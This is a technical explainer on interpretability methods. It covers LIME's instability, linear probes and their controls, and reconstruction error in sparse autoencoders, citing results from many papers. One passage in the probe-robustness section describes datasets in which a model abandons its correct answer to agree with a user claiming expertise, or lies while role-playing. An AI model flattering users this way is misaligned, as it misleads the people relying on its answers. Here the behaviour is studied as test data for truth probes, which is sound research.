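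With nonlinear models, the bandwidth matters again. For a model trained on wine data, Garreau and von Luxburg found a coefficient that was negative at some bandwidths and positive at others. They recommend a large bandwidth and consider the software's default satisfactory. A larger bandwidth makes the sign more dependable, but it also makes the surrogate less local. At a very large bandwidth, all samples count equally, so the coefficient reflects the difference between the average output inside the input's bin and the average over all samples.

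Similar analyses exist for text and images. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that LIME gives sensible explanations of linear models and simple decision trees. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that, for smooth models, the coefficient LIME assigns to a patch resembles the sum of its pixels' integrated gradients. A pixel's integrated gradient is the model's average sensitivity to that pixel as the image changes from a blank reference to the original.

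### Different answers from repeated runs

These formulas assume a very large number of samples. With fewer, LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs, because it draws new samples at random. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one patient's breast cancer prediction, drawing 1,000 samples and selecting five of 30 features each time. Only three features were selected in every run.

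To measure this, they divided the number of features two runs had in common by the number that appeared in either. Two runs that each pick five features score 0.11 if they share one, 0.25 if they share two, and 1 if they share all five. The averages below come from 20 runs on single test cases. The sepsis model was a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's record hour by hour, and LIME chose from 600 features.

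| Case | LIME, top feature | LIME, top five | S-LIME, top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis, patient 1 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Sepsis, patient 2 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

For the second sepsis patient, two runs typically shared only one or two of their five features. A doctor who ran LIME once would not have known this. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that LIME spends most of its time running the network, so the obvious way to speed it up is to use fewer copies, which makes the inconsistency worse.

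### Which problems the repairs solve

S-LIME, the fix in the last column, increases the number of copies as needed. Before it selects a feature, it tests whether the leading candidate would probably still beat the runner-up with a new set of copies. If not, it draws more copies and starts again. When the gap between two features is half as large, telling them apart takes about four times as many copies, and no number can separate an exact tie. Zhou and colleagues therefore capped the number of copies, at 100,000 for the sepsis model.

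Taking more samples reduces sampling noise, which is all Zhou and colleagues set out to do, but it doesn't address the choice of neighbourhood. For the cubic, more samples would give a slope of 0.6h² more reliably, whatever the value of h. As the number of samples increases, LIME converges to the zero coefficients that Garreau and von Luxburg found, so more samples would only make that error more consistent. Zhou and colleagues also warn that a linear model with a few features may not suit a recurrent network at all.

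Altered copies can also be unlike any real input, so the surrogate may describe behaviour that never occurs in use. One fix is to fit the surrogate to training examples near the input instead. This also removes the randomness, but it requires access to the training data, and *OptiLIME* (2020) notes that the fit may be poor where training examples are scarce. *OptiLIME* proposes choosing the bandwidth by weighing stability against fit. That doesn't settle the choice for the cubic, because the fit is equally good at every bandwidth and stability has no bearing on which changes the reader cares about.

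*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys many other variants, including versions for graphs, survival models and time series. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) changed the components instead of the sampling or the weights. They explained a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. Standard superpixels group pixels by colour and position, so they often cut across the lines and blocks of text on a page. The researchers compared them with boxes drawn around the text and with plain grids.

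They measured how similarly repeated runs ranked the components (1 means identical rankings) and tested the rankings in two ways. The deletion test covers the components from most to least important and tracks the network's score, which should fall quickly if the ranking is right, so a low result is good. The insertion test uncovers them in the same order, and a high result is good.

| Components | Agreement between runs | Local R² | Insertion | Deletion |
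|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes, plus the rest of the page as one component | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |

Text boxes did better than either kind of superpixel on every measure. But local R² would have been a poor guide for choosing components. The last row has the highest R², but it also has the worst deletion result and a much lower insertion result than text boxes alone. Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC, the other superpixel method, but its rankings are far less consistent. Each set of components produces different altered pages, so these R² values are for fits to different data.

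Better components don't solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, since the method still blacks out parts of the page. The deletion and insertion tests also use partly covered pages, so they can't show whether the explanation holds for ordinary documents. Still, although their average local R² never exceeded 0.57, the new components based on page layout exposed a fault that superpixels often hid. The network had learned to use the identification codes on this dataset's pages as a shortcut.

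## Linear probes and what they leave unexplained

A linear probe predicts a chosen property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal activations, whereas LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probing to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks.

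### How to train a probe

1. Collect sentences in which people have labelled every word with its part of speech.
2. Run the network on them, leaving its weights unchanged, and record the activation h for each word at one layer.
3. On most of the sentences, fit a matrix A and a vector b so that softmax(Ah + b) gives the correct label a high probability. (Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.)
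4. Measure the probe's accuracy on the remaining sentences.

A linear probe's high accuracy shows that a linear function can read a property from a layer, but it doesn't show that the network uses that property. Suppose one layer of a loan-scoring network holds two numbers, income and age, and the next layer gives age a weight of zero. A probe on the first layer would read age perfectly, even though age has no effect on the decision.

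A probe's accuracy measures its errors on the property, but not how much of the activation it leaves unexplained. An activation in Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers, and a yes-or-no probe depends on only one direction in that space, so changes along the 8,191 directions perpendicular to it don't affect the answer. The ignored part can also contain information about the same property. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, extracted five mutually perpendicular directions, each of which separated true statements from false ones across many kinds of text.

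### Did the probe just learn the task?

Activations usually reveal which word they belong to. A powerful probe can therefore memorise that "dog" is a noun, even if the network does nothing with parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping that tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can only learn these tags by memorising them word by word. They defined

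selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 45 possible tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to ten directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

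The large nonlinear probe beats the linear probe by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags and by 21.6 on the random ones, so its slightly higher accuracy on the real tags isn't evidence that it reads the network better. On a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the probe with one large hidden layer was more accurate on randomly assigned rules (93.0%) than on real grammar (92.3%). Linear probes also memorise a lot.

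Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to read there.

A control task assumes that the activations themselves don't help with the random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this, because its own probe reached 74.5% on random tags and so looked unselective, although a different test had ranked it as the most selective. The control also has to match the shortcut that the researcher suspects. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when researchers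 copy it into another run. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing.)

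### Measuring the effort in bits

Hewitt and Liang had to choose a probe's size by hand to make it selective. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, avoid this choice by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Their *online code* works as follows:

1. Send the first t₁ labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
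2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Send the next block, at −log₂ p bits for each label, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and repeat.

The total length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − sum over later labels of log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If the property is easy to read, the probe might already give the correct answer a probability of 90%. The other 900 labels then take 0.152 bits each, for a total of 237 bits. If the labels are random tags on words that rarely recur, the probe does no better than chance, and the total stays at 1,000 bits. So a property gets a short code if a probe can learn it from few examples.

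Voita and Titov applied this to the same tagging task, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Encoding the labels without any prediction would take about 5.2 million bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173,000 bits | 302,000 bits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96,000 bits | 515,000 bits |
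| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115,000 bits | 717,000 bits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags is much longer. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten probe sizes. The probe was more accurate on the random tags at eight of those sizes, but the code for the real tags was shorter at all ten. They got similar results with a code that transmits the probe's weights explicitly.

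### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should not restrict probes at all. If the aim is to find out how much information an activation R carries about a label T, the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy, its average −log₂ p, is never lower. So

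I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − cross-entropy of the probe

A better probe always brings this bound closer to the true value. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the information and one that learns the task. Pimentel and colleagues add that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so they see no reason to penalise a probe for doing it.

Their argument implies, as they prove, that the activations of BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the raw text. Different sentences practically never produce identical activations, so in principle the sentence can be recovered from its activations, and a perfect probe would reveal facts about English but nothing about BERT.

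"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" compares BERT with a baseline that gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, the entropy of the part-of-speech tags is 3.61 bits. A deep probe on BERT leaves 0.23 bits of uncertainty and one on the baseline leaves 0.39, so BERT's gain is 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages tested, the gain was zero or slightly negative. Perfect probes could never produce a negative gain, so even these strong probes missed some of the information in BERT's vectors.

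Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a definition of how easy information is to extract. Restricting probes to linear maps is a crude definition, which code length refines. Which probe to use depends on the claim. A developer who wants to guarantee that activations no longer reveal a patient's identity needs the strongest probe available, because an attacker could use it too. A linear probe suits a researcher who wants to know what the next layer could extract with a weighted sum.

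### Probing networks with random weights

Researchers can also judge a probe's score by changing the network instead of the labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a simple probe trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using activations from a BERT whose weights were all random. The activations were averaged over each of 300 review sentences. The probe did better than chance even though the network was untrained. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average retains some information about which words the sentence contains.

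The paper turns this into a significance test. Researchers train the same probe on B copies of the network with fresh random weights and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p is about 0.01. Even 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05.

On 1,000 review sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was significantly better than probes on random copies of the model. The advantage over the copies grew in later layers, so the result doesn't show that BERT fails to represent sentiment. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies, and by much less than they beat always guessing the most common part of speech.

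In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. After all the random layers, R² was still 0.38. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so near the end of the network, but most of the geography that a probe could read was already in the word vectors.

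Voita and Titov had made a similar comparison using code lengths. When they replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, the layer 1 probe's accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code length grew from 192,000 to 294,000 bits.

### Testing whether the network uses the property

A property that training has made easy to read may still play no part in the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test for use by removing the property and running the rest of the network. For a probe with a single direction w, removal means replacing h with

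h − (w · h / w · w) w

so that nothing is left along w. A new probe can often find the property along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and removing their directions until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Before any removal, it was right 94% of the time, because its input included the word it had to predict.

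| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 11.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
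| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 58.5% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified the start of a phrase far better than chance, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy after removal, though six points are too few to establish much. BERT might also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the final one. When the target word was hidden, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9% for starts and 56.2% for ends.

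The top row shows a weakness of the method. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, whatever the property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the tests with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label, calculated from that label's average activation. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the property while changing the activations as little as possible. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words after each kind of removal.

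| Method | Grammatical relation removed | Same number of random directions | Part of speech (45 types) removed | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7% | 4.7% | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% | 94.0% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 86.8% | 93.7% | 71.0% | 94.0% |

With the original method, random removal did more damage than targeted removal in both cases, so the test gave no evidence that BERT uses either property. The precise methods do give such evidence, but the apparent importance of grammatical relations falls from 85 percentage points to 15 or 7. These methods remove only what a linear probe can read, so a network that used a nonlinear encoding of the property could perform just as well after the removal.

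Researchers can also push an activation along the probed direction and see whether the output changes as expected. Ying and colleagues did this in Llama-8B with directions for truth, and measured the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones as the log of their probability ratio. Directions specific to one kind of truth, such as factual statements, increased this preference by 0.05 on average. The general direction, which had predicted truth well across all kinds, lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and the test covered only factual questions. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output.

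An intervention in *Legible Failures* (2026) worked better, raising accuracy in all eight models. The models had to keep track of which entity went with which obligation. Whenever a probe's reading disagreed with the model's answer, the researchers pushed the activation towards the probe's reading, without looking up the correct answer.

### Accuracy on new kinds of input

A probe's accuracy can fall sharply on inputs unlike its training data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth in language models failed on simple negations, which suggests that the probes had learned something that merely correlates with truth.

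Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of true and false statement in Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind and transferred well to the other four. On two kinds of lying, the AUROC fell to about 0.55. In one, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt asked the model to play a dishonest person, so true statements counted as lies. Yet a single linear probe trained on all the data did well on everything, so there was a suitable direction that training on the narrower sets hadn't found.

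This happens partly because the activations vary mainly along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 directions. Weights along the remaining directions hardly affect a probe's training score, so they are almost arbitrary. Ying and colleagues measured the similarity between two probes' weights, counting each direction in proportion to how much the test data varied along it. This measure accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary measure. It requires a probe trained on the new data, so it is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

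A new dataset usually differs from the old one in several ways at once. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes in four language models to recognise correct answers to medical exam questions, then varied three of these differences one at a time.

| Change | Average loss of AUROC |
|---|---|
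| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Same facts in another writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection (MMLU-medical) | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

A nonlinear probe did not do meaningfully better, so the linear form was not the main limitation. The probes also did no better than the much simpler method of asking the model whether the answer was correct and reading off the probability of "yes".

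In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable. The table shows a small nonlinear probe on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best for that model. A score of 1 means the probe ranks the answers perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

| Probe's training data | Short answers | Long answers |
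|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the model's probability for its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe beat the model's own probability only on familiar data. The scores depend on how the researchers judged correctness, and the probe held up better when another language model was the judge. Linear probes trained afresh on each dataset still worked, so the activations still contained the information, but their relationship to correctness had changed.

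*Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar loss, of 37.9%, for probes that grade language learners' writing, and suggests that the probes had partly learned to recognise languages and topics. But some probes do transfer, such as those in *Legible Failures*, which were trained once and left unchanged. In all six models tested, they detected errors better than the model's own confidence did, whether the new inputs had unfamiliar vocabulary, different distracting text or a different amount of interference.

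## What is left over when a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct the whole activation, so researchers can study the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that its features miss.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation x into a list of feature activations f:

f = σ(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

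Its decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's direction and adds up the results:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, which together form the dictionary. Here σ is a function that sets nearly all the feature activations to zero on any one input. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + S(f)

where S is a penalty on active features. In a TopK SAE, σ keeps the k largest values, which fixes L0 at k, so S is zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the same limit to a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more than k active features and others fewer. A JumpReLU SAE keeps every value above a threshold that it learns for each feature, and S is proportional to the number of active features.

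This design relies on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a network represents concepts as directions and that an activation is the sum of the few directions that apply. For example, the activation for the token "Canada" might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun" (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, *Sparse but Wrong*, 2025).

The error is ε = x − x̂, so

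x = b_dec + (sum of active features) + ε

An activation x equals its SAE reconstruction x̂ plus an error ε, however bad the SAE is, because ε is defined as whatever the reconstruction misses. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2024) uses this decomposition to trace how features affect a model's behaviour, such as its choice between "has" and "have". It keeps ε as a separate term because without it the later layers would receive x̂ instead of x, and the researchers would be explaining a model with different predictions. They can also measure the effect of ε as they would a feature's, by replacing its value with its value on another prompt. If the model's choice changes a lot, the features alone don't explain it.

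### How much of the error is predictable

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the reconstruction error has any structure. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fit linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the rest.

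One regression predicted the squared length of the error, ‖ε‖², from the activation x. It explained 70% to 95% of the variance in most cases, but less in the first and last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as token identity or activation length, did much worse except in the earliest layers.

A linear function can predict a vector's squared length if the vector is a sum of features. Suppose three perpendicular features always have strengths of 2, 3 and 1 when they are active. If only the first two are active, the squared length is 4 + 9 = 13. The probe 2d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃, where the d's are unit vectors along the features, also gives 2 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 13, and it is exact for every other combination. We would therefore expect the high scores if much of the error consisted of features the SAE hadn't learned.

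Another regression predicted the error vector itself. R² ranged from 15% to 72% and was lower for SAEs with more features or a higher L0. The regression did more than correct the length of SAE reconstructions, which tend to be slightly too short (by about 10% in the Gemma SAEs). The predicted error didn't point in almost the same direction as x, as it would have if the linear map had only stretched the reconstructions.

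Engels and colleagues call the predictable part *linear error* and the rest *nonlinear error*. These made-up numbers show how the two can change as a dictionary grows:

| Dictionary | Total FVU | Share of error that is linear | FVU from linear error | FVU from nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Large | 0.20 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.15 |

In the middle layers of both Gemma models, a larger dictionary reduced the linear error at a fixed L0, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with larger dictionaries, although there were few SAEs to compare. The nonlinear error also fell when L0 rose.

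Small and large SAEs had trouble with the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error on that token well. So a researcher can predict which tokens a large SAE will reconstruct badly before training it.

### Can a larger dictionary close the gap?

Gao and colleagues, who trained the SAE for GPT-4, had found that reconstruction error falls with dictionary size towards a level above zero. Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources:

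- *Absent features* are concepts that the model represents but the dictionary lacks. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, cite an SAE with 34 million features that had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although the model, Claude 3 Sonnet, could list them all.
- The *dense component* is any part of the activation that isn't a sum of a few features, such as noise.
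- *Introduced error* comes from the SAE itself, when it gets the strength or direction of a feature slightly wrong.

A larger dictionary leaves out fewer features, but it doesn't remove the dense component, and the introduced error seems to stay about the same. If the nonlinear part of the FVU stays at 0.15, as in the table, no dictionary with that L0 can explain more than 85% of the variance. When Engels and colleagues extrapolated their results for Gemma 2 9B, the total error levelled off above the nonlinear error, so some linear error would remain too. The extrapolation assumes the trends continue well beyond the SAEs they had.

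They suspect that nonlinear error is mostly introduced error. To test this, they treated SAE reconstructions as if they were original activations, so that they knew the true features, and then added noise. Noise added to the SAE's output, which imitates introduced error, correlated at 0.90 with their estimate of that error. Noise added to its input, which imitates the dense component, correlated with the estimate at only 0.14. But the method didn't work on artificial activations built from random directions, so it depends on real features being arranged like the ones SAEs learn.

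Linear and nonlinear error also differ less than their names suggest. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each. The SAE trained on nonlinear error had an FVU of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for linear error, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. One might expect a bigger difference if nonlinear error contained no learnable features. Both kinds of error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

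A better encoder reduced the error only slightly. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed but searched for the best combination of features for each activation. This cut the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. SAE reconstructions from the preceding attention and MLP steps and the previous layer were somewhat more useful, predicting 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

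Another option is to explain the model on a narrower range of inputs. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs for the Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than general-purpose SAEs, and some of their features stood for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The error was smaller and less of it was linear, as one would expect if the dictionary was missing fewer features. But by O'Neill and colleagues' own measure, the nonlinear part of the FVU was higher than for general-purpose SAEs.

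### Are SAE errors unusually harmful?

In 2024 Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random points at the same distance from the original activation. At every layer, substituting the reconstruction changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high. Gurnee called the SAE errors "pathological". If they are, reducing the distance between x and x̂ may not make an SAE more faithful.

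The objection to this result is that Gurnee's baseline used random errors that were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. Changes in directions where activations vary little may hardly affect the model. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found that such changes have much less effect than random changes that match the mean and covariance of real activations.

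They also found that moving an activation towards another real activation had more effect than moving it towards a matched random one. Heimersheim later became less confident in this comparison. Moving an activation x towards another activation y means adding a multiple of y − x, which also removes some of x, and that removal may have an especially large effect.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, avoided this by using the difference between two unrelated activations, y − z, scaled to the size of the SAE error. They tried both real and matched random activations, on about two million tokens. They reproduced Gurnee's result with the original baseline, but with either new baseline the KL divergence was generally close to that of the SAE reconstruction. In layer 6 the two were nearly the same for SAEs with a range of L0 values. In other layers the match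 varied considerably, and they don't explain why.

Both results can be right because they compare SAE errors with different baselines. SAE errors do more damage than random noise of the same size, but usually about as much as a realistic change of that size, such as the difference between two real activations. This means SAE errors aren't pathological, but it isn't very reassuring. If the linear representation hypothesis is correct, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of the model's own features, so the model should react to it.

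The pattern is different for *end-to-end* SAEs. Researchers train them to preserve the model's output rather than to rebuild the activation, so they generally have large reconstruction errors but a low KL divergence. Lee and Heimersheim lengthened these errors without changing their direction. The model's predictions hardly changed until the error reached a length of about 50, a little over half the average distance between two activations, then changed rapidly. For ordinary SAEs, the effect grew much as it did for the realistic baseline.

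Averages over ordinary text may also hide tasks that depend on the error. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an AI Safety Camp project report, examines how Gemma 2 2B predicts the verb form after phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate". The researchers replaced the residual-stream errors at the last word with their means in all but the last two layers. Performance fell to 0.13, on a scale where 1 is the original performance and 0 is the performance when everything is replaced with its mean. It rose to between 0.75 and 0.85 when they also restored about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values.

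So the errors in earlier layers appear to help produce those later features. They might contain intermediate steps of the computation that no SAE at those layers had learned. A commenter on the report suggested instead that the later layers malfunction because x̂ without its error is unlike anything they received in training. But when the researchers transferred only the errors from a prompt with the other verb form, the model shifted towards that form, which suggests that the errors contain information about the particular prompt.

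### How the wrong features can fit better

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this can favour the wrong dictionary. If L0 is lower than the number of concepts actually present, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing concepts that tend to occur together.

For example, suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They occur together in 40% of inputs, each occurs alone in 10%, and neither occurs in 40%. The SAE may use only one feature per input and, for simplicity, has no constants b.

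| Feature directions | Squared error when both are present | Squared error when one is present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Mixed: (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

When both concepts are present, the correct dictionary has to leave one out entirely. The mixed dictionary always has some error, but its average error is less than a third as large. If the SAE could use two features at once, the correct dictionary would have no error.

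Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same thing when they trained SAEs on artificial activations with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned every concept correctly. With an L0 of 5, its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. They also prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it.

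Concepts that rarely occur together cause a similar problem, because each feature picks up a negative amount of the other concept. For example, the feature for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter. An L0 that is too high also produces mixed features, but many features are still correct, and the SAE recovers if L0 falls to the right value during training. An SAE that starts with too low an L0 doesn't fully recover.

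Nobody knows the true concepts in a language model, so researchers have to estimate the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between pairs of feature directions, since features that share concepts point in similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used only a few SAE features also worked best at roughly that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

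This is better evidence that some L0 values are too low than that 200 is correct. For one Gemma layer, the similarity was almost flat over a wide range of L0. In another, an L0 of 750 seemed too high for some features and too low for others. If so, no single value would suit the whole dictionary. But if the estimate of 200 is roughly right, the SAE is harder to interpret, because a reader would have to make sense of about 200 features for every token. Too low an L0 could then also explain some of the nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found, since many of their SAEs had an L0 of about 60 and the error shrank as L0 rose.

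Setting L0 correctly may not be enough for an SAE to find the true features either. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive a formula for the solution an SAE reaches and conclude that an SAE generally can't recover all the true features unless they are extremely sparse. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that SAEs trained from different random starting points can still have different dictionaries after their reconstruction error stops improving.

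### Equal error, different information

Even if two SAEs have the same L0 and squared error, a probe may recover different information from their reconstructions. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this with an example of two inputs, whose activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Property 1 is present only in the first input and property 2 only in the second. The table shows a linear probe's output for each property on the input that has it. The probe is trained with a penalty on large weights, which keeps these outputs below 1.

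| Activations | Squared error | Reading of property 1 | Reading of property 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction A: (1.5, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Reconstruction B: (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

A and B each use one feature per input and have the same squared error, but A distorts only property 1 and B distorts only property 2. B is therefore the better choice for studying property 1, but comparing their FVU or L0 wouldn't show this.

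Deshpande therefore adds a term to the training loss. At each step, the method fits probes for random targets to both the original activations and the reconstructions, and penalises the SAE when the two sets of probes make different predictions. Deshpande compared three SAEs trained this way on GPT-2 small with three ordinary ones that had the same starting weights and training data. The added term reduced the disagreement between probes by 10.6% to 11.4%, with practically the same reconstruction error and L0.

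The new SAEs clearly preserved 67% to 69% of random targets better than the ordinary SAEs did, but the ordinary SAEs clearly preserved another 9% to 10% better. When Deshpande inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, the new SAEs had a 1% to 2.6% lower KL divergence on ordinary text, but were 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points less accurate at completing a sentence with the right name. The probes are refitted to each reconstruction, so they can adapt to it, while GPT-2's later layers keep their original weights.

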